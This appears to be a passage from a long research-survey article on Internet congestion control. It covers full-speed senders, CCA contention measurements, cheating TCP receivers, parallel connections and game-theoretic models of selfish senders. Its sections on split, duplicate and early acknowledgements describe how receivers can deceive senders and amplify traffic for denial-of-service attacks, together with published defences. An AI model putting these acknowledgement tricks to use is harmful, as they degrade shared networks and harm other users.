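Speed caps limit the damage an unrestrained sender can do. A subscriber with an upload cap of 50 megabits per second cannot send faster than that, whatever software they run. If providers also add capacity before their links fill up, the Internet may no longer depend on voluntary restraint to stay stable. Some researchers have tested this idea by modelling a network in which no sender slows down when the network is congested. Others have asked whether congestion control algorithms still determine who gets bandwidth.

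### A network where everyone sends at full speed

*Is the "Law of the Jungle" Sustainable for the Internet?* (Bonald, Feuillet and Proutière, 2009) models sources that always send as fast as their access links allow, however many packets they lose. It assumes ideal erasure coding, in which the sender mixes the blocks of a file into an almost unlimited supply of different coded packets, and the receiver can rebuild a file of 1,000 blocks from any 1,000 of them. Duplicates therefore cannot fill the network as they did in the kind of collapse Nagle described. Real codes come fairly close to this ideal. McCullough and colleagues cite one that needs about 3% more packets than the file has blocks.

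In most of the network layouts that Bonald and colleagues studied, efficiency stayed above 90% as long as each source was 10 to 100 times slower than the network's links. Slow sources help because a link overloads only when many of them are active at once. Suppose transfers arrive at random and need 80% of a link's capacity on average. If each source runs at a tenth of the link's speed, about eight are active on average, and more than ten, enough to overload the link, are active about 18% of the time. At a hundredth of the link's speed, about 80 are active on average, and more than 100 are active only about 1% of the time. Losses would prolong the transfers and raise these figures somewhat.

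Networks whose routes form a loop do much worse. In the simplest case, three links with a capacity of 1 form a triangle, and each of three flows crosses two of them. Every link then carries one flow that has just entered the network and one that has already crossed another link. Suppose each source sends at rate 1, and let y be the rate at which a flow leaves its first link. On that link it competes with a flow that arrives at rate y, and the router drops the same fraction of both, so

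y = 1/(1 + y),

which gives y ≈ 0.62. On its second link, the flow meets a new flow arriving at rate 1, and only y/(1 + y) ≈ 0.38 gets through. If the sources had slowed down, each flow could have had 0.5. The difference is capacity that each link spends on packets that the next link drops.

The loss grows as more sources become active on each route.

| Combined sending rate on each route | Rate after the first link | Rate delivered | Share of the best possible |
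|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 17% |

Cyclic networks are unstable in the model because a buildup of unfinished transfers reduces useful delivery, which leaves still more transfers unfinished. Suppose new transfers bring 0.2 units of data per second to each route, only 40% of what the triangle could carry. Deliveries fall behind permanently once the active sources on each route can together send more than 3.2 units per second. Slow sources make this breakdown much less likely. If each source sends at a hundredth of the link's speed, the breakdown would require more than 320 simultaneous transfers on each route, when about 20 would be normal.

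Even slow sources can waste much of a network's capacity if total demand stays too high. In *Patterns of Congestion Collapse*, Kelly, Floyd and Shenker (2003) simulated voice calls of 80 kilobits per second on rings of 8-megabit links, so each call needed 1% of a link's capacity. They derived a formula that matched their simulations with RED routers almost exactly. When demand is two and a half times the ring's capacity, the formula puts goodput at 69% of the maximum if each call crosses two links, and at 45% if each crosses five. Kelly and colleagues called the wasted packets "dead packets" and noted that these do no harm where each path has at most one congested link. They also warned that their layouts were not realistic enough to predict losses on real networks.

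### Decongestion control

Raghavan and Snoeren (2006) had already proposed running a network this way on purpose in *Decongestion Control*. Their protocol, Achoo, streams coded packets until the receiver reports that it has decoded a whole batch. Routers enforce fairness by dropping packets only from flows that exceed their max-min share. In the triangle, each flow would get half of its first link and lose none of that share on the second, which would eliminate the waste.

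The proposal's main attraction is its incentives. If everyone already sends at full speed through fair routers, sending more packets brings almost no benefit. A sender can still improve its goodput by adjusting its code, but that takes nothing from anyone else.

An Achoo sender does have a reason to use its own access link carefully. Suppose A and B each have an access link of 10 megabits per second, and both send at full speed to C over a link that carries 14, so each gets 7. A then starts a second flow to D, whose link carries only 2, and divides its 10 megabits equally between the two flows. Its flow to C drops to 5, while 3 of the 5 megabits it sends towards D are wasted. A finds that it can slow the flow to D without reducing what arrives there, so it gives the spare capacity to the flow to C, which returns to 7.

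Raghavan and Snoeren conjectured that dead packets would do little harm on the Internet, because most losses happen on slow access links and not in the fast core. McCullough and colleagues tested this on maps of two networks, the European research network GÉANT2 and Level 3's commercial backbone, with fair dropping at every router. On GÉANT2, they raised demand to 50 times capacity.

| Sending rule | GÉANT2 goodput (Gbps) | Level 3 goodput (Gbps) |
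|---|---|---|
| Best possible fair sharing | 192 | 266 |
| Up to 20% faster than data is arriving | 186 | 263 |
| Full speed | 162 | 228 |

The full-speed senders achieved about 85% of the optimum even though they produced about 1,675 gigabits per second of dead packets on GÉANT2. Nearly all of these were harmless because no other flow could have used the capacity. The harmful ones, which McCullough and colleagues called "zombie packets", came to only 31 gigabits per second. Bonald and colleagues had found that fair routers let full-speed senders use a network completely, but this did not always hold in these larger networks. In *Congestion control as a hot topic in IETF*, Lochin (2013) reported preliminary simulations of a network like an Internet provider's, which also suggested that such a system could work.

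Most of the remaining loss disappeared when senders limited themselves to sending at most 20% more traffic than was getting through. McCullough and colleagues describe this rule as self-interested, but each sender in these two tests had only one flow, so it had no other traffic of its own to protect. It lost almost nothing by slowing down, and doing so mainly helped other senders. Even in these tests, the last 10% or so of efficiency depended on mild voluntary restraint.

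The goodput figures also leave out delay. The simulated routers dropped excess packets without queuing them. With ordinary drop-tail routers, full-speed senders would keep the queue at every bottleneck full. A queue that takes 100 milliseconds to empty would delay every packet by that much, including those of a phone call. Coding adds more delay because the receiver has to collect enough packets to decode a batch. Opening a connection also becomes difficult, because the single packet that accepts it would probably get lost on a congested path. Raghavan and Snoeren suggested sending several copies of such short messages.

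Senders also could not switch gradually to full-speed sending without fair routers. In a shared drop-tail queue, full-speed flows would crowd out TCP, as the UDP flow did in Floyd's simulation, so users who still slowed down would lose out even if total efficiency were high.

### Congestion without contention

Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023) hypothesise in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* that the Internet no longer has any common situations in which competition between congestion control algorithms (CCAs) mainly determines how much bandwidth a flow gets.

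Brown and colleagues distinguish this competition, which they call contention, from congestion. Congestion means only that a link has more traffic than it can carry. Contention means that long-running flows share a bottleneck and their algorithms determine how they divide it. Thousands of short web transfers can overload a link without contention, because each ends before its algorithm can adjust. The remedy is then to reroute traffic or add capacity. In 2014, for example, Netflix's traffic overloaded its connections to Comcast. Since video streams mostly send at the rate the video needs, Brown and colleagues argue that a different algorithm would not have solved the problem. The companies reached a commercial agreement and upgraded the connections.

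Contention requires at least two flows that meet all of these conditions:

- They share part of a path.
- The bottleneck is on that part.
- They wait in the same queue there.

Brown and colleagues argue that commercial incentives make this combination rare. Customers who pay for fast service complain or leave if they don't get it, so many providers upgrade their links to other networks to keep them below 60% to 70% full. When traffic rose in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, members of Internet exchange points in Europe and the United States expanded their connections by up to 20%. Providers also sell several speed tiers, which gives them a reason to hold each customer to the speed they paid for. One study Brown and colleagues cite found routers dropping traffic above a set rate on 7% of the paths it measured. This figure excludes providers that delay the excess instead, which is harder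 to detect. Cellular networks already separate users' traffic, and large companies can allocate capacity centrally on their private networks, as Google does.

Contention can still occur between one customer's own flows, but most flows are short, and most of the bytes come from video, which needs limited bandwidth. Even streaming a video game takes only 20 to 30 megabits per second. Many large services also have servers inside or directly connected to access providers' networks, so the customer's own line is often the only place where their flows could compete. A 2014 study found that the application, the sending computer or the receiver limited more than 60% of traffic. This supports the argument, but the network may still have limited a substantial minority of traffic.

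### What the measurements show

Brown and colleagues looked for contention in speed tests that users ran in June 2023 through M-Lab, a project that publishes Internet measurements. They first removed flows that had too little data or were unlikely to face contention. They then searched for sudden changes in a flow's throughput, which might mean that another flow had started or stopped competing with it.

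| Outcome | Flows |
|---|---|
| Too few data points | 5,761 |
| Limited by the application or receiver | 4,008 |
| Probably on a cellular link | 90 |
| Remaining | 35 |

Only 35 of 9,894 flows remained, and most of those showed few changes in speed. The result is weaker than it looks. Brown and colleagues dropped more than half of the flows for lack of data, and those flows may have faced contention. They counted a flow as limited by its application or receiver if it spent any recorded time in that state. They classed a flow as cellular if its round-trip time varied by at least 100 milliseconds, but a long queue on a home line can cause the same variation. A steady speed does not rule out contention either, because two long competing flows would both look steady once their shares had settled.

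Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such data cannot settle the question, since it does not show what would have happened if the sender had been more aggressive. They propose to settle it with a probe flow that repeatedly raises and lowers its rate while they measure whether the other traffic on the path responds. On an emulated link, the measure was clearly higher against long Reno and BBR flows than against video, short transfers or constant-rate traffic. They had not yet run the test across the Internet.

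Later work has not filled the gap. *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, by Philip, Seshan and colleagues, which cites sources from 2025, reports that there are no measurements of how fairly connections share the contested links in the Internet's core, partly because outsiders cannot measure those links. An earlier study by Amogh Dhamdhere and colleagues found no widespread, persistent congestion on the links between access providers and the transit and content networks directly connected to them. Contention needs a congested link, so this finding makes contention less likely on those links, but it does not cover home lines.

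Philip and colleagues also describe providers differently, writing that most do little to manage congestion between users. Both descriptions can be true, since speed caps do not determine how customers share a link further inside the network. In laboratory tests, one file-sharing service left competing services with as little as 16% of their fair share. Algorithms therefore still matter when flows compete, though these tests cannot show how often that happens.

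The answer also depends on the link and how many people share it. On a 300-megabit-per-second line, four people can each watch a 4K video at 50 megabits per second and leave 100 unused. On a 50-megabit line, one such video and a software update cause contention. Shared links in poor or remote areas can be far more crowded. If 100 flows share a 1-megabit-per-second link with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, each flow's share is 1,000 bits per round trip, a twelfth of a 1,500-byte packet. A TCP sender cannot shrink its window below one packet, so it relies on timeouts, which can starve some flows for about 20 seconds at a time. Brown and colleagues expect wireless providers in these areas to isolate their customers from one another, but leave the question open.

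### A different lesson from 1986

In 1986, a single workstation could send data about 180 times faster than the long-distance lines could carry it, whereas Bonald and colleagues' favourable results hold only when sources are 10 to 100 times slower than the links. Senders also filled those lines with duplicates, which good coding would have prevented. On this view, restraint was essential then because one computer could swamp a link and nobody could add capacity quickly. The Internet's later stability would owe more to investment and speed caps than to a continuing habit of cooperation.

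The evidence doesn't show that the network would stay stable without restraint. Providers see links that are 60% to 70% full, but most large transfers still slow down after losses or delays. M-Lab's speed tests also used congestion control algorithms, CUBIC and BBR, so neither source shows how full the links would be if senders stopped responding. Speed caps protect the network from home users' uploads, but most traffic flows the other way, from fast servers to slower homes. If a server ignored losses and sent 1 gigabit per second to a customer with a 50-megabit-per-second line, 95% of its packets could cross the core before a router near the customer dropped them.

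Capacity planning also works best for demand that providers can foresee. Kelly and colleagues gave the example of the two hours after an earthquake, when wasting capacity on dead packets would do the most harm. During the pandemic, providers added capacity, but European regulators also asked Internet services to reduce their sending rates.

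## How much a cheating sender or receiver gains

The rival explanations of why senders kept slowing down also differ on how tempting it was to cheat. If users gained little by cheating, their restraint can be explained without a norm, penalty or price. Researchers have studied what happens when a receiver misleads an honest sender, when a program opens many connections, and when a sender ignores losses altogether.

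### Receivers that mislead the sender

In *TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver*, Savage, Cardwell and colleagues (1999) pointed out that cheating takes a motive and an opportunity. A web server's operator can make it send too fast but has an economic interest in sharing bandwidth. Someone downloading a page wants more speed, and their computer can cheat to get it even though it only receives data, because the sender sets its speed from the acknowledgements that the receiver returns. Savage and colleagues found several ways to exploit this, all of which follow from the TCP standard rather than from programming errors.

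The simplest trick is for the receiver to split acknowledgements. TCP counts data in bytes, but during slow start the sender adds a whole packet to its window for every acknowledgement of new data. A receiver can acknowledge a packet of 1,460 bytes in three pieces of about 487 bytes. Each acknowledgement adds a packet, so the window grows from one packet to four in a round trip, instead of the two an honest receiver would get. After three round trips it reaches 64 packets instead of 8.

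A receiver can also send duplicate acknowledgements. Three duplicates trigger a fast retransmit, and each one after that lets the sender send a new packet, because a duplicate normally means that another packet has left the network. A receiver that keeps sending duplicates therefore gets a new packet for each additional one.

With early acknowledgements, the receiver confirms packets that are still on their way. The sender measures a shorter round trip, so its window grows faster. The receiver can also confirm packets that never arrived, which hides the losses that should have slowed the sender down. But the sender will not retransmit an acknowledged packet, so a browser would have to request the missing part of the file again.

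Savage and colleagues built a cheating receiver in fewer than 75 lines of Linux code. It worked against every popular operating system, although Linux 2.2 resisted split acknowledgements and Windows NT 4 resisted repeated ones. It fetched most web pages in two round trips. An honest connection starting with a one-packet window needs six round trips to deliver a 60-kilobyte page.

### The nonce and its fate

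A sender can block two of these tricks by itself. It can wait to enlarge its window until the receiver has acknowledged a whole packet, and it can ignore duplicate acknowledgements once they outnumber the packets in transit. Early acknowledgements are harder to stop because the sender has to find out whether the receiver has the data.

Savage and colleagues proposed a nonce, a random number that the sender puts in each packet. The receiver has to return the running sum of the nonces, which it cannot compute if a packet is missing. A one-bit nonce is enough, because a receiver that resorts to guessing has a one in two chance of hiding one loss but less than a one in a thousand chance of hiding ten separate losses.

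A selfish receiver has no reason to install the nonce option, because it limits what the receiver can do. Savage and colleagues suggested combining the nonce with ECN, in which routers mark packets instead of dropping them, and giving less service to receivers that did not take part. In 2003 the IETF published an experimental version, Spring, Wetherall and Ely's *Robust Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Signaling with Nonces*. A sender can use either of two codes to declare that it supports ECN, and its choice of code carries the nonce. A router marks a packet by overwriting the code, so a receiver trying to hide the mark has to guess which code the sender chose.

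Hardly anyone used the nonce. *Relaxing Restrictions on Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN) Experimentation* (Black, 2018) cites a survey of popular web servers based on 2014 data. None of the 581,711 servers tested over IPv4 used both codes. Four of the 17,028 tested over IPv6 did, but faulty equipment along the path could explain that. The nonce worked as specified, but the IETF retired it, and L4S now uses the second code to label its packets.

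### Early acknowledgements as a weapon

A receiver that doesn't want the data can do much more damage. *Misbehaving TCP Receivers Can Cause Internet-Wide Congestion Collapse* (Sherwood, Bhattacharjee and Braud, 2005) describes an attacker who requests large files from many servers and acknowledges the data before it arrives. One 40-byte acknowledgement can cover a full window of 65,535 bytes, so each byte the attacker sends can make the servers send up to 1,683 bytes. With very small packets and an option that enlarges the window, the theoretical maximum is over 32 million bytes.

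They estimate that five attackers on lines of about 45 megabits per second could match the peak traffic of the Slammer worm, which filled many access links in 2003. A larger group might cause lasting congestion collapse across much of the Internet. Spare capacity at the network's edges would make this worse, because well-connected servers would send the traffic.

Sherwood and colleagues could not responsibly test that prediction, and they did not know how many attackers it would take. Their real-world test used one attacker and one server behind a 10-megabit connection. Another user's download of a 100-megabyte file normally took 89 seconds. It took 780 seconds when the attacker used a home DSL line, and 1,552 seconds when the attacker was on the server's local network. Depending on its operating system, a server sent between 41 and 252 times as much traffic as the attacker. This was far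 below the theoretical maximum but still enough to crowd out other users.

One proposed defence needs to be installed only on the server. At random moments, the server holds back one packet. An honest receiver reports the gap and gets the packet one round trip late. A cheating receiver cannot tell whether the server held the packet back or the network lost it, so it acknowledges a packet that was never sent, and the server detects the cheating.

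QUIC, the newer transport protocol that carries HTTP/3, makes this check easier because a server can skip a packet number without delaying any data. But the standard leaves the check optional, and *MAY is not enough! QUIC servers SHOULD skip packet numbers* (Navarre and Bonaventure, 2025) reports that 11 of 16 server programs did not perform it. In a laboratory test, a client with a 5-megabit-per-second line got one of these servers to send 1.5 gigabits per second, 300 times what the line could carry.

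That figure measures the harm, not the cheat's gain, because the client still received at most 5 megabits per second. As some of Felten's readers had argued, a greedy user benefits only where other people's traffic shares the bottleneck. Even then, the speed of the user's own line limits the gain. If ten flows share a 100-megabit link equally, a cheat with a 50-megabit line can raise its rate from 10 megabits per second to at most 50. A cheat whose own line is already the bottleneck gains little beyond a faster start.

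### Parallel connections

A user can also get more bandwidth without breaking TCP's rules by opening several connections. Suppose ten users share a link, and nine of them run one long transfer each. If the tenth opens k connections and all connections get equal rates, that user's share of the bandwidth is k/(k + 9).

| Connections opened by one user | That user's share | Share of each other user |
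|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 9.1% |
| 4 | 31% | 7.7% |
| 6 | 40% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 53% | 5.3% |

With ten connections, the user gets 10/19 of the link. The first few connections bring most of the gain, and the other nine users share the loss.

Web browsers had a different reason to open several connections. Most files on a web page are too small for flows to settle into stable shares of the bandwidth. Under HTTP/1.1, the web protocol from the late 1990s, each connection spent much of its time waiting. Each also started slowly, as *HTTP/2 connection coalescing* (2016) explains, so opening more of them let a browser get more data at the start. With an initial window of three packets, six connections can deliver 18 packets in the first round trip instead of 3.

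Tests cast doubt on how much parallel connections helped. Choffnes, Lange and colleagues (2006), in *On the Use of Parallel Connections in Web Browsers*, found a benefit for very large pages and on networks without losses. Under more realistic Internet conditions, parallel connections could make a page respond up to ten times more slowly than a single one, because setting up each connection took more time than the faster download saved. Gettys (2009), an editor of the HTTP/1.1 standard, wrote that one connection had also been fastest in the protocol's own tests. In his view, extra connections mainly made up for badly written programs.

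Browser makers opened several connections anyway. In *Number of persistent connections per HTTP server?*, a message to a mailing list on network design, Minshall (2002) recalled a feeling around 1996 that opening four connections was "evil". But he thought most browsers had always used four, and that the people who wrote the standard might have written "two" to soften the criticism.

Browsers then raised their limits on parallel connections. *Roundup on Parallel Connections* (Souders, 2008) lists two connections per server for Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2, four for Safari and Opera, and six for the new Internet Explorer 8 and Firefox 3. Websites could multiply these limits by spreading their files over several host names. On a test page with 30 host names, Internet Explorer 8 opened 180 connections. On dial-up lines, it reverted to two per server.

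The public debate was mostly about whether web servers could handle the load, and operators had ways to protect their servers. In 2010 a connection limit, apparently set by Souders's own hosting company, broke his test page in most browsers. Such a limit protects the server but not the other traffic on the links between the server and its users.

The IETF changed its advice to fit what browsers did. Nottingham (2009), who chaired the group revising HTTP, proposed dropping the limit of two connections and asking programs to be conservative, since the fixed number had proved impractical for many applications. In the same discussion, Gettys wondered whether extra connections still did much harm to others, and said he had seen no data. Two years later, Nottingham commented under Souders's post that congestion control was the real problem, and that a browser with eight connections to each of ten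 host names could put a third of a megabyte into the network at once. He added that Gettys was by then speaking out against the practice at IETF meetings.

HTTP/2, published by the IETF in 2015, removed much of the reason for parallel connections by letting many requests share one. Its standard advises against opening more than one connection to the same host and port, and HTTP/3 has a similar rule. In a 2022 discussion of these rules, Bishop, the editor of HTTP/3, leaned towards letting more host names share a connection. A browser that uses a single connection loses some of its advantage, because one loss then slows all of its traffic. Under HTTP/2, a missing packet also delays every request on the connection, because TCP delivers data strictly in order. HTTP/3 avoids that delay by using QUIC. Neither protocol prevents a client from opening more connections, and some clients still do.

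Download accelerators had less reason to change. They fetch large files, so they can gain the long-run shares in the table. They can also get around a server's speed limit on each connection. Parallel connections also partly explain why the file-sharing service Mega crowded out its competitors in the laboratory tests reported in *Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024).

### Streams that do not slow down

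An unresponsive flow can take a large share with a single connection. Suppose a video stream sends a constant 8 megabits per second over a 10-megabit link. The TCP flows on that link, however many there are, must share the remaining 2 megabits.

| TCP flows on the link | Rate of each TCP flow (megabits per second) | Equal share for every flow (megabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
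| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 39 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A user with ten TCP connections gets less bandwidth as more people join, but the stream still gets 8 megabits per second. That is four times an equal share when the stream competes with four TCP flows, and 32 times when it competes with 39.

If the router drops the same fraction of everyone's traffic and the stream competes with four TCP flows with round trips of 100 milliseconds, the TCP-friendly formula gives a loss rate of about 5%. The stream then delivers 7.6 megabits per second and the TCP flows share 2.4. A 5% loss would hardly matter for a file sent with good erasure coding, but it can ruin video, because compressed frames depend on earlier ones and one lost packet can corrupt the picture until the next complete frame.

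Early streaming and voice programs came close to this example, though at much lower rates. Many used UDP and sent at a rate fixed by the recording or by the method of encoding speech. Such traffic led Floyd and Fall to call for penalties in routers. RealPlayer, one of the most popular players of the late 1990s, could use UDP. Its maker soon added a way to switch between versions of a recording made for different connection speeds, so a listener on a poor connection heard lower-quality sound instead of constant gaps.

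From the late 2000s, most recorded video moved to ordinary web connections, which passed through firewalls that blocked UDP and let providers use the same servers and caches as for web pages. The provider stores each video at several quality levels, cut into segments of a few seconds, and the player chooses each segment's level according to how fast the previous ones arrived. TCP carried the segments, so the video had congestion control whether or not its provider cared about fairness.

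Live calls cannot wait for retransmissions, so they still mostly use UDP. Modern calling programs lower the picture quality when losses or delays increase, since a call with long delays is hard to use. A voice call cannot reduce its data rate as much, but it needs only tens of kilobits per second.

So for these applications, slowing down often helped the sender's own users. A constant stream also gains little from more capacity than its content requires. An 8-megabit video looks no better at 20 megabits per second, whereas a file transfer can use all the capacity it gets.

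### Mild cheating spread and extreme cheating did not

*An Empirical View on Content Provider Fairness* (2019) cites earlier measurements in which most Internet flows followed the basic rule of halving their window after a loss. The browsers' parallel connections are consistent with that finding, because each connection still backed off.

Receivers could have gone much further. More than 25 years after Savage and colleagues described early acknowledgements, Baerts, Navarre and Bonaventure showed the IETF in *Opportunistic ACKs in TCP* that the trick still worked against Linux. Yet there are no reports of any operating system using it to speed up its owner's downloads. Cloudflare's QUIC software had the flaw until 2025, but the company found no sign that anyone had exploited it (*Defending QUIC from acknowledgement-based DDoS attacks*, 2025).

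This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a careful cheat is hard to distinguish from a fast connection, and QUIC encrypts its acknowledgements. Baerts and colleagues suggested several reasons why nobody had fixed TCP. The trick might cause too little trouble, attackers might find it easier to build a large botnet, simple speed limits on each connection might be enough, or operators might not be monitoring their outgoing traffic.

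Small gains explain part of the pattern, but not why the same companies treated the two methods so differently. Microsoft raised its browser's limit to six connections despite mixed evidence that this helped, but it is not known to have made Windows acknowledge data early, even though this was easy to program and made pages load faster. The risk of losing data is one reason to avoid early acknowledgements, but it does not apply to split ones. The difference may also reflect a norm among operating system developers that allowed programs to open more connections but did not allow computers to misreport what they had received.

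## What happens if every sender is selfish

A sender's gain from cheating depends on other senders' restraint. In the earlier example, the user who opened ten connections got 53% of the link because the other nine users kept to one. If all ten users open ten connections, each gets 10% again. Researchers have used game theory to work out where this escalation ends and how well the network would then run.

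### The game

The players are senders that share a bottleneck. A player's strategy is whatever it can choose, such as its sending rate or its number of connections. Its payoff is usually its goodput, sometimes minus a penalty for delay or lost packets. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The price of anarchy measures how far the worst such equilibrium falls short of the best possible outcome.

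Park, in *Congestion Control*, a set of lecture slides, gives a version with two senders. The payoffs are in megabits per second.

| | Bob slows down | Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| Alice slows down | 5 each | Alice 1, Bob 9 |
| Alice does not | Alice 9, Bob 1 | 3 each |

Whatever Bob does, Alice gets more by not slowing down, and the same is true for Bob. They end up with 3 megabits each when they could have had 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it depends on the assumption that mutual selfishness wastes 4 of the link's 10 megabits. The models below differ mainly in whether selfishness causes such waste.

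### Why a first-in, first-out queue invites escalation

An overloaded first-in, first-out queue drops about the same fraction of everyone's packets. If a sender's rate is x, the others send Y in total and the link's capacity is C, the sender gets

C × x/(x + Y).

A sender's goodput always rises with its sending rate x, so a sender that cares only about goodput has no reason to stop increasing x unless a higher rate also brings some penalty.

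Chung and Pyrga (2009), in *Stochastic Stability in Internet Router Congestion Games*, let each lost packet cost a sender g times what a delivered packet is worth. With n senders and a drop-tail queue, there is then a single equilibrium, as long as g is no more than n − 1. The total load is

C × (1 + 1/g) × (n − 1)/n.

For ten senders, the formula gives these results:

| Cost of a lost packet (g) | Load as a multiple of capacity | Packets lost |
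|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 44% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 9 | 1.0 | 0 |

Restraint appears only when losses hurt a lot. Random Early Detection (RED) still left significant congestion in their model.

Kelly and colleagues had derived an equivalent formula in 2003 and pointed out that the loss rate doesn't depend on the link's capacity. If a provider doubles the capacity, the senders double their load and lose the same share of packets as before. This weakens the case for relying on spare capacity instead of restraint, but it assumes that senders always want more bandwidth and value each extra unit equally. If each extra unit is worth less to them than the last, a bigger link does reduce losses.

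Fair queuing would eliminate the losses in this model. Even with fair queuing, a greedy sender may send too much and lose packets if its available bandwidth changes unpredictably, because doing so lets it use any extra bandwidth as soon as it appears.

### Shenker's comparison of queue rules

In *Making Greed Work in Networks* (1995), Scott Shenker, one of the designers of fair queuing, asked which queue rules would produce good results from selfish users. In his model, each user chooses a sending rate and dislikes having packets waiting in the queue. Users may differ in how they weigh speed against waiting, and the router doesn't know their preferences.

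Under first-in, first-out service, each user's share of the queue is proportional to its rate. Shenker compared this with a rule called Fair Share, which gives every user top priority for traffic up to the slowest user's rate. Users who send more get second priority for their traffic between that rate and the next-slowest user's rate, and so on. The number of packets a user has waiting therefore doesn't increase when a faster user speeds up.

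Suppose user A sends at 20% of the link's capacity, while user B raises its rate from 60% to 70%. The table shows the average number of packets each user has waiting.

| Queue rule | A's packets, before and after | B's packets, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First-in, first-out | 1.0, then 2.0 | 3.0, then 7.0 |
| Fair Share | 0.33, then 0.33 | 3.7, then 8.7 |

With first-in, first-out service, B's extra traffic doubles A's queue. With Fair Share, B bears the whole cost.

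The difference grows with the number of users. Suppose each user's benefit is its rate minus 0.01 for each of its packets in the queue, and the link's capacity is 1. The highest possible total benefit is then 0.81, reached at 90% load.

| Number of users | Total benefit, first-in, first-out | Total benefit, Fair Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

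Fair Share reaches the optimum here because all the users have the same preferences. Shenker proved that no rule in a broad class can guarantee an efficient equilibrium for every mix of preferences. But Fair Share does guarantee exactly one equilibrium, which users can find by simple trial and error and in which nobody would prefer another user's combination of speed and waiting. It also limits the harm that even a malicious user can do to others. First-in, first-out service guarantees none of this, and its selfish equilibria are never efficient. Under that rule, when there are more than two identical users, their adjustments can make the rates swing more and more widely.

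Shenker saw selfishness as more than a threat. He argued that a single algorithm for everyone would lag behind new applications and always be vulnerable to cheats. He counted opening several TCP connections as cheating and expected it to become widespread, as it soon did in web browsers.

### Routers that cannot tell flows apart

Fair Share and fair queuing require a router to identify the sender of each packet. In *Oblivious AQM and Nash Equilibria*, Dutta, Goel and Heidemann asked what a router can achieve without this information if it drops every packet with the same probability. In their model, senders care only about goodput.

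If every sender is selfish, an equilibrium requires very steep penalties. A sender with 1/n of the traffic that raises its rate by n% increases the total load by only 1%. To cancel the sender's gain, the router must cut the fraction of packets it delivers by about n%, but an overloaded drop-tail queue cuts that fraction by only about 1%. Dutta and colleagues proved that neither drop-tail nor RED has an equilibrium under these assumptions, so senders would keep increasing their rates.

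Dutta and colleagues then changed RED so that drops depend on the queue that the load would create in an unlimited buffer. This version has an equilibrium, but an inefficient one. If drops start at an average queue of 2 packets and reach 100% at 24, goodput by their formula is 71% of capacity for two senders, 54% for ten and 18% for a hundred. Another design, EN-AQM, keeps goodput above a fixed minimum however many senders there are. However, they showed that under any rule of this type, adding senders makes the equilibrium so sensitive that the senders would struggle to find it.

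*A Packet Dropping Mechanism for Efficient Operation of M/M/1 Queues* (2011) reports a much better result for a rule similar to RED. Without the rule, the price of anarchy grows at least in proportion to the number of users. If the router drops packets with a probability that rises linearly with the total load, there is a single equilibrium, and the designer can bring it as close to the optimum as they like. But the users in this model want low delay as well as high throughput, so they already have a reason to limit how much they send.

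### Akella's TCP game

Real senders usually let TCP set their rate through its rules for increase and decrease, rather than choosing a rate directly. *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) used analysis and simulation to find the equilibria that would result if each flow chose its own constants for these rules to maximize its throughput.

When senders recovered from losses using Reno's method and routers used drop-tail queues, selfish flows still used the network fairly efficiently. When senders used SACK, a newer recovery method, the equilibria were very inefficient, whether routers used drop-tail or RED. Akella and colleagues concluded that the earlier Internet could have withstood selfish senders but the Internet of 2002 was vulnerable to them.

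The difference comes from how the sender recovers from a burst of losses. A flow that adds 20 packets per round trip can overfill a queue by up to 20 packets at once. Reno recovers poorly from several losses in one window and often has to wait for its timer to expire and go back to slow start, so an aggressive Reno flow slows itself down. With SACK (selective acknowledgement), the receiver can report exactly which packets have arrived, so the sender can resend only the missing ones. As Floyd explained in *Issues of TCP with SACK*, a flow that loses several packets from one window then behaves much as Reno does after losing one. SACK made TCP work better for honest users, but it also removed a penalty that had discouraged selfish ones.

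Christin, Grossklags and Chuang (2004), in *Near rationality and competitive equilibria in networked systems*, restate the SACK result as a formula. If a flow adds α packets per round trip and the other flows add A in total, its goodput is

C × α/(A + α).

The first-in, first-out formula applies here too, with the size of the increase in place of the sending rate. A sender that can change only its increase does best by making it as large as possible. One that can change only its decrease does best by not slowing down at all after a loss, so at equilibrium every sender has effectively turned off congestion control.

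That did not happen, although SACK was spreading quickly. Akella and colleagues suggested that users might find it technically difficult to change their computers' behaviour. Christin and colleagues added that senders may not bother to change it for a small gain. If n flows start with the standard increase of one packet and one of them raises it by K, that flow gains at most K/n of the link's capacity. With 1,000 flows and K = 9, the gain is about 0.9% of capacity.

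This explanation is weaker than it looks, because the same change gives the cheating sender almost ten times its previous bandwidth, and a user who compares download times would notice that. The gain is small only relative to the whole link, so the argument works best where altering TCP takes a lot of effort.

Akella and colleagues proposed a simple router rule, based on CHOKe, that made the selfish equilibria efficient again without the overhead of fair queuing. Chung and Pyrga note that this result assumes all flows use TCP, and that the number of queued packets CHOKe must compare with each new packet depends on the number of greedy flows.

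### Choosing the number of connections

Opening several connections at once, as download accelerators did, was an easier selfish strategy than rewriting TCP. *TCP Connection Game* (Zhang, Towsley and Gong, 2005) models users who run standard TCP but choose how many connections to open. If they care only about goodput, each one opens as many as possible.

The link stays full in this model, so total goodput doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues instead measured inefficiency by how much traffic the users have to send to fill the link. As the maximum number of connections rises, the loss rate approaches 100% and the price of anarchy grows without limit.

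But it grows slowly. The next table applies their equations to ten users on a 12-megabit-per-second link with a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds.

| Connections per user | Packets lost | Traffic sent, relative to one connection each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 13% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 59% | 2.4 |

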